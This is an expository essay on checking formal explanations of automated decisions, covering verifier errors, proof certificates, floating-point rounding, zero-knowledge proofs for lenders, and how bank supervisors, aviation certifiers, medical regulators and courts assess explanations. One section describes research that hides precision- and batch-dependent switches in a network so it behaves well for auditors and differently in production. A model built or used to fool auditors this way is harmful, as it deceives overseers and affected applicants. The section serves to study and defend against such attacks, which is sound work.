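Engineers usually write questions about neural networks in VNN-LIB. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that VNN-LIB has no formally defined meaning. A property of an image classifier that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The engineer also has to rewrite every "always" claim by hand as a search for an exception, and few people would notice a mistake in such a file.

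Yes-or-no inputs cause another problem. A lender might store a clean record as 0 and a missed payment as 1, but engineers commonly set the verifier to search every value in between, because listing the permitted values separately makes the search much slower. The verifier may then return an approved applicant with a payment record of 0.5. An "always" proof remains valid, since a proof for every value from 0 to 1 also covers 0 and 1. But the explanation may include an unnecessary input because the only counterexample to dropping it is an impossible applicant, and a claim that some change would alter the output may be false. The engineer should therefore check that each counterexample is a possible application, then run it on the deployed system.

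The network is also only part of the program. Cordeiro and colleagues divide verification into three proofs: that the network has some property, that the property still holds after code converts real-world data into the network's numbers and back, and that the whole program then behaves as required. The diabetes program that confused pounds with kilograms failed at the conversion, so a correct proof about its decision tree would not have revealed the fault.

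Most verifiers read networks in a file format called ONNX. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, converting a network to ONNX is still largely manual and unverified, and the format has no formal semantics. For example, its documentation defines convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence.

Engineers sometimes simplify the network on purpose. For this case, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving both that the simplified network has the property and that its range of outputs covers everything the original can do. Without the second proof, the guarantee applies only to the simplified network. For example, Iser's *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* describes Asteryx, which trains a random forest to imitate a black-box model around one case and then computes exact explanations of the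 forest. Boumazouza and colleagues warn that guarantees from such substitute models may not hold for the original. The applicant therefore receives a post-hoc explanation of the original model's decision, even though the explanation is exact for the forest.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight software verifiers on 912 questions about neural-network code, with three settings for the mathematical functions the code calls. Six of the eight gave at least one wrong verdict. One of these, CBMC, gave 371 right answers and 121 wrong ones in its worst setting. The two verifiers that made no mistakes, 2LS and DIVINE, each settled at most 14 of the 912 questions in any setting.

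Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms, including all of CBMC's. An engineer can expose a false alarm by running the supposed counterexample. But one tool, PeSCo, wrongly passed between 10 and 27 programs, depending on the setting, and these passes come with no counterexample to run.

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it close to infeasible to verify a mature neural-network verifier, which is a large library running on several platforms. It is easier to have the verifier output a proof and check that proof with a much simpler program.

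### Replaying a proof

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, illustrate such certificates with a toy network. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1, and computes

a = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = 2b − a

Can y lie between 4 and 5? Marabou, a neural-network verifier, finds that it can't, and the proof goes like this:

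1. Marabou splits the problem at b. Either b is off and equals 0, or it is on and equals x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1. Within each case every constraint is linear.
2. For each case, Marabou writes down a multiplier for every equation. Here it is enough to take the last equation once and ignore the others: 2b − a − y = 0.
3. The checker computes the largest value the left side could have, using a ≥ 0 and y ≥ 4. With b off, this is 2×0 − 0 − 4 = −4. With b on, it is 2×1 − 0 − 4 = −2. The left side has to equal zero, so both cases are impossible.
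4. The checker confirms that the two cases leave nothing out.

The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints like these has no solution. The checker only multiplies, adds and compares, so its code can be short.

Certificates can still be long, because the number of cases may double with each neuron. They can also contain unnecessary steps. In the toy network, b is never above 1, so the second calculation alone would have ruled out both cases. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) deals with shrinking these proofs.

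The checker could have bugs too. Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and rounds its numbers. Desmartin and colleagues wrote another that uses exact arithmetic, in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving theorems about them. They proved that the calculation in step 3 is sound and that splits like the one in step 1 cover every possibility, but left a proof of the complete checker for later.

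On 90 proofs about a robot's navigation network, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average, while the exact checker, in Imandra, took about 106 seconds. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose for ease of proof. A lender could easily wait two minutes to check one disputed refusal. At 106 seconds each, 200,000 refusals a year would take one processor about 245 days, although a rule such as "a missed payment always leads to refusal" needs only one proof for everybody it covers.

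*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) takes the same idea further, using certificates made of exact fractions so nobody has to trust the solver. But many verifiers produce no certificates. In Cordeiro and colleagues' comparison, Marabou produced them, but αβ-CROWN, one of the best performers in the field's annual competition, did not. FAME's explanations of larger networks rely on bounds from the CROWN family, so readers have to trust the software that computes those bounds.

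SAT solvers, which handle purely logical formulas, are further ahead because they produce certificates that formally verified software can check. Iser concludes that explanations based on them fully satisfy the criterion of correctness. This is true of the formula, but no certificate can show that the formula matches the model.

### Checking the explanation program

An explanation program has to track which inputs it has allowed to vary, and a bug in that tracking can make the explanation wrong even if every solver answer is correct.

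One remedy is to prove the explanation program correct. *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (Hurault and Marques-Silva, 2023) does this for monotone models, such as the loan rule, by proving the algorithms correct in the proof assistant Coq and extracting a working program from the proofs. *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) extends the work to listing explanations, again for monotone models.

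For other models, the engineer can check each explanation instead of the program. In a sufficient reason, the listed inputs guarantee the output and none of them is superfluous. Checking the guarantee requires one certificate, and checking that no input is superfluous requires one counterexample per input. For the refused applicant's missed payment, the engineer needs a certificate that nobody with a missed payment gets approved, and one approved applicant with a clean record. The sufficient reasons for the Australian credit data had about nine inputs on average, so checking a typical one would require a certificate and nine ordinary runs, one per counterexample. If the verifier ran out of time on some input, the counterexample for that input will be missing.

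### Rounding

Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. In the common single-precision format, whole numbers start to go missing above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use sums like these to show the effect:

| Sum, from left to right | Exact | Single precision | Double precision |
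|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result of a floating-point sum depends on the precision and the order of the additions. In a neural network, the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many cases the computer handles at once. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard first showed that rounding can invalidate a verifier's guarantee, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020).

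Szász and colleagues built such sums into a digit-recognition network as hidden switches. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, classified 0.11 per cent correctly when it processed digits one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed them in batches of ten. A dishonest lender could use a switch like this to make its system behave well when an auditor submits applications one at a time and differently when it processes the nightly batch.

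Szász and colleagues then tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers on the altered networks. All ten missed the precision switch and the hardest of the three order-based switches. The researchers are right that none of these verifiers is safe against a deliberate attack, though the hardest switch did not activate in any of the eight environments they tested.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined how much rounding matters when nobody has tampered with the network. Murray tested a formally verified tool that guarantees that no small change to an image alters its classification, assuming the network computes with exact real numbers. On three ordinary networks, Murray's search found no test image whose guarantee failed at the usual size of change. It found failures only at sizes tens of thousands of times smaller.

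Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect afterwards. The two steps almost cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in floating point. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the tool still issued guarantees for 9,549 of 10,000 images. At least 24 of those guarantees were false. On a similarly altered network for colour photographs, at least 370 guarantees, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

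To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs and requires that much extra margin. The new tool rejected every guarantee that the searches had refuted. The extra margin reduced the share of handwritten digits with a guarantee only from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent, but it reduced the share of colour photographs with one from 46.1 to 18.9 per cent. Measuring the network's rounding errors at higher precision raised the share for photographs to 33.0 per cent. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), but not the Python program that applies it. AI systems helped write the Rocq proofs, and Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, where the proof checker could have missed a mistake.

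Rounding threatens verified explanations of images in the same way, since they differ from these guarantees only in holding some inputs fixed.

Rounding is easier to handle in credit models. A scorecard that adds whole-number points never rounds. A lender with a neural network can convert it to fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding is easier to bound. Alternatively, the lender can fix the order of operations and use a verifier that matches the deployed network's order, precision and rounding. For ordinary code, soid's formulas already include the rounding.

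### The log and the version

To test the log and the version together, the engineer can rerun the logged inputs on the archived program. A matching result is weak evidence if the program outputs only "approve" or "refuse". The refused applicant failed all three of the lender's conditions, so if the log wrongly recorded one of them as met, the rerun would still produce a refusal. If the model computes a numerical score, the lender should log that too, because a wrong input will usually change the score.

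Rerunning the program cannot catch errors that were already in its input data, such as somebody else's missed payment recorded in the applicant's file. The applicant may be the only person who can spot these errors, which is a good reason to list the inputs in the letter.

To record which version of the model made each decision, the lender can store a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file with it. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. The fingerprint should also cover the surrounding code and libraries because, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, machine-learning software may merge a network's layers or switch algorithms to save time.

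### When the applicant can't see the model

Most of these checks need access to the model, and lenders keep their models secret. A lender could therefore decide with one model and explain with another that looks more innocent. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, try to prevent this with two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a short string that ties the lender to one set of weights without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a computation on secret numbers was correct, and reveals nothing else about the numbers. For a LIME explanation, the procedure is:

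1. The lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights and fixes LIME's settings.
2. The applicant submits an application and a random number. The lender combines this with a random number of its own, to which it has also committed, and uses the result to generate LIME's altered applications. Neither side can pick convenient ones.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that it computed both from the committed model.
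4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

For LIME's fitting step, the lender only has to prove that the reported coefficients are close to the best possible ones, which takes less work than repeating the whole step inside the proof.

With standard LIME and 300 altered applications, generating a proof took at most about a minute and a half and checking it took 0.12 seconds. The proof was no larger than 13 kilobytes. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 neurons, and a variant of LIME that starts from the nearest opposite decision took almost five minutes. The method also required rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent. A lender would have to make its real decisions with the rounded model for the proof to apply to them.

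The proof shows that the lender ran LIME as promised, but it doesn't show that LIME's explanation is accurate. In the loan example, LIME's coefficient for a clean record was 0.75 or 0.02, depending on one setting. A commitment stops the lender from changing that setting for each applicant, but not from choosing one at the start that makes its model look good. The applicant would also need to see any credit bureau data that the lender adds to the application.

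Another gap, which Yadav and colleagues acknowledge, is that a lender can train a model to discriminate while producing harmless-looking explanations. *ZKBoost* (2026) addresses part of this with zero-knowledge proofs that a committed boosted-tree model was trained on a committed dataset using a stated procedure. Such a proof would rule out a secret extra goal in training, but not a biased dataset.

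The same cryptography could in principle cover formal explanations. Any claim with a certificate that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof, so a lender could prove that it holds a valid certificate for "a missed payment always leads to refusal" without revealing the model. The obstacle would be the length of the certificates.

### Whether the checks ever end

A sceptic could object that these checks defeat the purpose of a formal explanation. The solver's output has to be checked, the checker has to be proved correct, and somebody still has to trust the translation and the hardware. An analyst who sends 3,000 applications through the live system at least tests the system that is actually deployed.

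An engineer who has proved a rule about a formula should also send randomly drawn applications through both the formula and the live system and compare the results. Each comparison tests whether the software was translated correctly into the formula, whether the two do the same arithmetic, and whether the deployed version is the one that was analysed. If the formula is wrong about common cases, a few hundred comparisons will probably show it. If 3,000 pairs of results all agree, the engineer can be about 95% confident that the two differ on fewer than one in a thousand applications of that kind.

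Each check relies on another, but the chain ends in arithmetic that a person could do by hand for the toy network. The remaining assumptions are specific, and someone can test each one separately by reading the example cases, replaying the certificate and comparing the fingerprints. If a test fails, the engineer also knows which conclusions to withdraw. A wrong version puts all of them in doubt, but ordinary rounding errors affect only those about cases near the cut-off.

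An estimate depends on the log and the version too. It also depends on the untested applications behaving like the tested ones. More runs are a poor way to confirm this when the exceptions are as rare as applications that reach the branch for the lender's own staff.

The reply is only as strong as the tests that have been run. Running inputs one at a time, however often, would not reveal a change in output that depends on batch size. For a scorecard or a small tree model with whole-number points, a lender can easily check nearly every link between the formal model and the deployed system, so the objection has little force. The objection is much stronger for a large network that runs on graphics processors with no certificate and no fixed order of operations. A lender using such a network should say that its explanation is proved for an idealised version of the model.

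## How supervisors, certifiers and courts check explanations

A lender that has tested or proved its explanations may still have to satisfy a bank examiner or a judge. Makers of flight-control software answer to certifiers, and makers of medical software answer to device reviewers. Aviation certifiers accept a proof as evidence about the program itself, while bank examiners mostly examine how the bank manages its models. The same explanation can therefore be checked closely in one industry and hardly at all in another.

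### American bank supervision

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced guidance from 2011 on the risks of using models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks check their own models. The people who do this should be expert and independent enough to criticise a model, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

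The guidance divides validation into two parts, followed by continuous monitoring. In one part, validators examine whether the model's design makes sense. For models that are hard to assess on theoretical grounds, the agencies suggest "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models. In the other part, validators compare the model's outputs with what later happened, for example whether borrowers it rated as safe repaid their loans.

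That comparison tests whether the decisions were good, not whether the explanations were accurate. The guidance mentions interpretability only once and does not call for the bank to check that an interpretability measure describes the model correctly.

In a 2021 handbook, the OCC told banks to decide whether a model's level of explainability suited its use, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025). The handbook also instructed examiners to assess whether a bank's risk ratings reflected explainability. The OCC rescinded the handbook in *Model Risk Management* (2026), along with a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

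The new guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It excludes rule-based software too, unless the rules are based on a statistical, economic or financial theory. In the loan example, the guidance would cover a neural network trained on old loan files, but not a language model that reads applications and writes reasons, and probably not the hand-written rule. It therefore excludes the software that is hardest to explain, along with the software that is easiest to explain by proof.

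Banks still have to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance excludes. The OCC announced in April that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

The guidance sets no pass mark, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though the agencies can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC and FDIC have also adopted a rule that ties "unsafe or unsound practice" to material financial risks, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026). Inaccurate refusal letters would seldom threaten a large bank's finances, so Regulation B is the stronger reason to get them right.

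### Canada's guideline and the BIS proposals

Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), asks about explanations directly. Its new *Guideline E-23* came out on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm Blakes, and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers every federally regulated financial institution and defines a model broadly enough to include AI and rules based on expert judgment. The hand-written lending rule would probably count as a model in Canada, although a low-risk model can avoid most of the requirements.

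Under OSFI's guidance, each institution sets its own explainability requirements, which can depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the effect on customers. Reviewers who did not develop the model then confirm that its outputs are "appropriately explainable". The institution reviews the requirements again when it deploys the model, and passes the explanations to the people who need them. OSFI added much of this after firms asked for more guidance during the consultation.

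The word "appropriately" lets each institution set its own standard. A model with known weaknesses can get approval if the institution has measures to compensate for them, or if the people responsible justify using it anyway. Two banks could review the same credit model, reach opposite conclusions about its explanations and both comply. For every model with more than negligible risk, OSFI does require the institution to record the version, deployment date, data sources and known limitations, which would help anyone who later checks a particular decision.

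Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, although the views are their own. They list five weaknesses of tools such as SHAP and LIME:

- The explanation may misrepresent the model's actual decision.
- A small change in the input can produce a drastically different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
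- Nobody has a universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The fourth weakness is the most awkward for a supervisor because an examiner who receives a SHAP chart has no agreed standard for rejecting it. If the examiner asked the bank which claim the chart supports, there would at least be a claim to test.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest several changes to supervisors' rules. Banks could set stricter explainability standards for riskier uses and apply several explanation methods instead of one. The second suggestion may give an examiner more to read without reducing their uncertainty. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, most had no principled way to choose between them.

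A more controversial suggestion is that supervisors could grant a waiver to a complex model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs unambiguously and significantly better than simpler models. In return, the bank would test the model's stability often, add human oversight and install "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. If the bank used the model to calculate its required capital, the supervisor could also limit how far that requirement can fall.

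These safeguards protect against bad outputs, but none of them checks a stated reason. That may be acceptable for a capital model, because no applicant is waiting for an explanation. It would not be enough for an American credit model, because a bank supervisor's waiver would not remove the duty to give accurate reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves say that performance must be weighed against the consequences of insufficient explainability. For a refused applicant, one consequence is being unable to contest the decision.

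They are also sceptical of the reasons that language models write for their own answers. Checking explanations is harder in practice when a bank buys the model, because the supplier may not disclose how it trained the model. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because they relied on third-party models.

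### Cases about inaccurate reasons

American examiners have checked explanations more closely when enforcing Regulation B. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car lenders whose models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. The lenders had not validated that their methods for picking refusal reasons were accurate. Examiners ordered them to test those methods, and the lenders reported back on the tests.

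This is one of the few cases in which a supervisor treated the explanation method as able to fail on its own. The bureau's account, published in January 2025, relied partly on the two circulars the bureau later withdrew and partly on the official comments to Regulation B, which remain in force.

State authorities can enforce similar duties. In July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office settled with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that employees who turned applicants down chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used, such as the loan default rate at the applicant's college. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another. It also alleges that when Earnest's program for generating reasons automatically failed to produce a specific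 one, an employee had to infer why the model had refused the application without being able to see the actual reason.

Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million. It also agreed to use interpretable models for its credit decisions and to have methods that "enable validation of the accuracy of each reason" on every notice. This is stricter than requiring a low average error rate, which would not show whether the reasons given to a particular applicant were accurate.

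The settlement requires Earnest to keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction and a record of how the company used that prediction, along with an inventory of each model's parameters and dates of use. It does not require Earnest to prove its reasons. An engineer needs most of the same records to rerun a decision. For a scorecard or a small tree model, a solver could then check the stated reason in seconds.

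Anyone can check for the drop-down fault without a solver. A lender can list every input its model uses and every reason its letters can contain. If an input that can cause a refusal has no matching reason, some letters will be wrong.

Another well-known case involved people rather than an algorithm. According to the CFPB, from 2015 to 2021 Citibank singled out credit card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian descent, and employees gave them false reasons for refusal. The bank agreed in 2023 to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million to customers. The CFPB (2025) ended its order against the bank early, on 16 October 2025, after the bank paid the penalty and met certain other obligations. A proof about the bank's software could not have exposed the false reasons, because they did not come from the software. An investigator would have had to compare the refusal letters with what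 the employees did.

More of this work may now fall to the states. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework for examining AI, as Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reports.

### How a proof can replace a test in aviation

Aircraft makers have to convince the authorities before their software is used in flight, normally by following DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. In Advisory Circular 20-115D, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts the standard as one way to comply with its rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching text.

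The amount of evidence required depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, while Level D software, whose failure could have only minor effects, must meet 26. The manufacturer submits its plans, then keeps requirements, designs, code, reviews and test results for the authority or its delegates to audit. The software passes if it meets every objective for its level.

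DO-178C requires engineers to derive tests from the requirements, not from the code. They then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. At Level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself, which engineers call modified condition/decision coverage. If an aircraft contained the loan rule, four tests would be enough:

| Test | High income | Clean record | Long time in the job | Output |
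|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Approve |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Approve |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in income, tests 1 and 3 only in payment record, and tests 2 and 4 only in time in the job. The output changes within each pair.

Measuring coverage also reveals code that nobody asked for. If the program contained the forgotten branch that approves the lender's own staff, no test based on the written policy would reach it, and the coverage report would show that the branch never ran.

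DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets engineers replace some of these tests with proofs. They have to show several things about the proof:

- The method is sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it is false. It may fail to reach an answer.
- The formal requirement means the same as the written one.
- Every assumption in the proof is justified.
- Someone has reviewed the results and explained any discrepancy.

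Soundness is a demanding condition. PeSCo, the verifier that wrongly passed some neural-network programs, would not meet it for programs of that kind.

A proof is done without running the code, so it produces no coverage report. DO-333 therefore requires other evidence that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing beyond them, such as unintended data flows. If a hidden branch in the loan program sent some applicants' files to the marketing department without changing any decision, every proof about approvals and refusals would still succeed, because none of them concerns where the files go.

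Engineers often prove properties of the source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it, so they have to show that the compiler preserved those properties. They still have to run some tests on the flight computer itself, because a proof about the software can't show that it works with that hardware.

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how Airbus replaced tests of small units of code with proofs for parts of its flight software. An engineer writes down what each function should do, and a tool tries to prove that the function does it. Airbus uses other tools to calculate the longest time a program can take or the most memory it can use, which are hard to find by testing because the worst case may never occur in a test.

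### What aviation requires of the proof tool

A faulty tool could approve faulty software, so DO-330, a companion standard, sets out how to qualify tools. Tool qualification level (TQL) 1 is the strictest and TQL-5 the least strict. The level depends on what a mistake in the tool could do and on how critical the aircraft software is:

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
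|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the flight software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks the software, and engineers use its result to drop other checks as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks the software, and could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A solver normally belongs in one of the last two rows. For TQL-5, the manufacturer must state what the tool has to do and show that it does so in the conditions where engineers will use it, but need not examine how the tool's developers wrote it. These requirements are surprisingly light for a program whose results may replace thousands of tests, though the separate requirement for a sound method partly makes up for this.

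Engineers can also avoid qualifying the solver. DO-178C requires qualification only when nobody verifies a tool's output by other means. If the solver writes a proof certificate, a small separate program can check it, and only that program needs qualification. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (2017), Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues prepared a qualification package for the model checker Kind 2, then showed that a qualified proof checker could verify Kind 2's certificates instead.

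Aviation certifiers therefore check the content of a formal explanation more thoroughly than banking supervisors do. But the explanation concerns what the software will do on every flight. After a crash, investigators may want to know whether the aircraft would have climbed if one sensor had given a different reading. They will find the answer in the certification file only if somebody proved it beforehand.

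### Learned components in aircraft

DO-178C does not work well for learned models. It requires engineers to trace the code to requirements, but nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a neural network serves. Code coverage is also of little use, because a network processes every image through the same loops. One photograph of a runway can exercise nearly all the code without showing whether the network recognises runways in fog.

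EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes two kinds of explanation by audience. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need to understand the system before and after it operates, which requires recorded data. Pilots and controllers need explanations while they are using the system, in a form and at a time that let them act. In November 2025, EASA moved towards formal rules by publishing a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on the trustworthiness of AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The consultation ran until February 2026, and the proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it.

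An explanation for a pilot has to be both usable and true, and the two have to be tested separately. Asking pilots whether they understand it would not be enough to establish that it is usable, since the engineers at Bosch overestimated their own understanding.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets no test for explanations. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. This also matters for proofs, because a proof about one set of weights no longer applies once the weights change.

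### Medical software that a clinician can review

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of medical software can depend on whether clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as a patient's records, and it must give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

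In January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. It now recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how well it did in validation. The clinician should see the relevant facts about the patient and be told if any are missing.

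The diabetes program that confused pounds with kilograms shows how useful this can be. A doctor who saw only "low risk" would have no reason to object, but one who also saw "body mass index: 0.05" would know at once that something was wrong, even without understanding decision trees.

However, software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the FDA does not review it before sale and the clinician has to check it instead. This works for a rule that the clinician can follow from the patient's data to the recommendation. It works much less well for a neural network with a SHAP chart, because the clinician can read the chart but cannot tell whether it matches how the network reached its recommendation. The law refers to the *basis* for the recommendation, so a developer who relies on a chart ought to have evidence that the chart shows that basis. The clinician's medical knowledge is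 a weak substitute for this evidence, because a wrong explanation can be medically plausible.

Software that analyses medical scans still counts as a medical device, no matter how well its results are explained. Its maker submits evidence to the FDA, which decides whether the product is safe and effective enough, or similar enough to one already on the market. This evidence is mostly about performance, such as how many tumours the software finds.

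In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines regulator published joint principles on transparency for such devices. The regulators ask makers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A maker can therefore follow the principles without explaining how the device reached a result. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA warns that displays meant to explain an output can mislead users unless the maker has designed and validated them for those users. Testing a display with doctors would show whether it confuses them, but the maker would also have to compare it with the model to check that it is accurate.

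There is a reasonable case for putting performance before explanation. A patient gains more from a scanner that finds tumours than from one that explains its mistakes well, and the FDA can measure missed tumours against biopsies, while there is no comparable test for explanations. But performance figures describe groups of patients, and a doctor deciding whether to overrule the software needs to know about the individual patient.

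### The English presumption and the Post Office cases

In court, an explanation must withstand challenges from the opposing party. Whether that party has a fair chance to challenge it depends on what each side must prove and who holds the records.

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement impractical, and Parliament passed a repeal in 1999 that took effect the following year. The common-law presumption then applied to computers as it did to other machines.

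The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches, for theft and false accounting. Its main evidence was often a branch shortfall shown by Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. To challenge this evidence, a sub-postmaster had to point to a fault in Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs and the detailed transaction data.

In *Bates v Post Office* (December 2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that its original version was "not remotely robust". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*, criticising the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon and to disclose what it knew. An Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024 without trying to establish what the software had done in each branch, which would often have been impossible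 after so many years.

One Horizon bug came to light in 2015. A sub-postmaster received £8,000 in cash and pressed a key to confirm it, but the screen did not close. Further presses recorded the same delivery again, bringing the total to four entries. Horizon's records then showed £24,000 more than the branch had received.

A correct formal explanation of that shortfall could still have helped to convict an innocent person. An engineer could have proved that Horizon's total was the sum of the recorded transactions, but the record listed four deliveries when there had been one. The proof would not have shown that each entry matched a real event, which was the evidence the court needed.

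Marshall, Christie and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, proposed a remedy in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (2021). The party relying on the computer would first disclose its known errors, its audits and how the operator managed changes. If those records were missing or raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the evidence was reliable. The procedure takes little work when the records are in order, and it places the burden of proof on the party with access to the logs.

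The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on reforming the presumption from January to April 2025. The main objection to reform, which also led to the repeal of section 69, is that almost every prosecution uses computer records, and courts would slow down if someone had to vouch for each text message and breath test. A rule could avoid this by requiring further evidence only where a case depends on what a program calculated, such as Horizon's balances, and not for stored text messages.

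### The proposed American rule

American federal courts have no equivalent general presumption. A party can authenticate a computer's output by describing the process and showing that it produces accurate results. If an expert presents the output, the judge also applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the expert's opinion to help the court, rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case.

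A party could avoid Rule 702 by presenting a machine's conclusion without an expert. In August 2025, the federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine-generated evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standards whenever the same evidence from a human witness would have to meet them. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The public could comment until February 2026. The rule is not in force and, under the usual timetable, could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

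The conditions in Rule 702 match the weak points of a formal explanation quite closely. In the case of the self-driving car that entered the intersection, a judge could ask:

| Rule 702 condition | Question about the proof |
|---|---|
| It helps the court | Does the formal query mean the same as the legal question? |
| Sufficient facts | Does the log show what the car's sensors reported? |
| Reliable method | Is the solver sound, or does it supply a certificate? |
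| Reliable application | Did the engineer analyse the version of the code that was in the car? |

Post-hoc explanations meet the third condition less easily. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research by Sebastian Bordt and others, who found that such explanations suit disputes poorly because they are ambiguous and open to manipulation. For instance, two experts could run SHAP correctly with different comparison groups and give the court different reasons. A judge can reduce the problem by making the parties agree on the comparison group before either side runs the tool.

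### What lawyers need from an autonomous system

Judson and colleagues designed soid around the way lawyers question a witness. An investigator asks a question and uses the answer to choose the next one. In their crash example, the investigator needed two different questions to tell the three cars apart, and a fixed report written before the trial could easily have left out one of those questions.

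The other side also needs to be able to run queries. If only the carmaker can run them, it can choose the ones that favour its case. The court could order the company to let the opposing expert query the same code and logs, under a duty of secrecy if necessary. Similar access would also have helped the sub-postmasters, who needed Horizon's records more than a better explanation of its totals.

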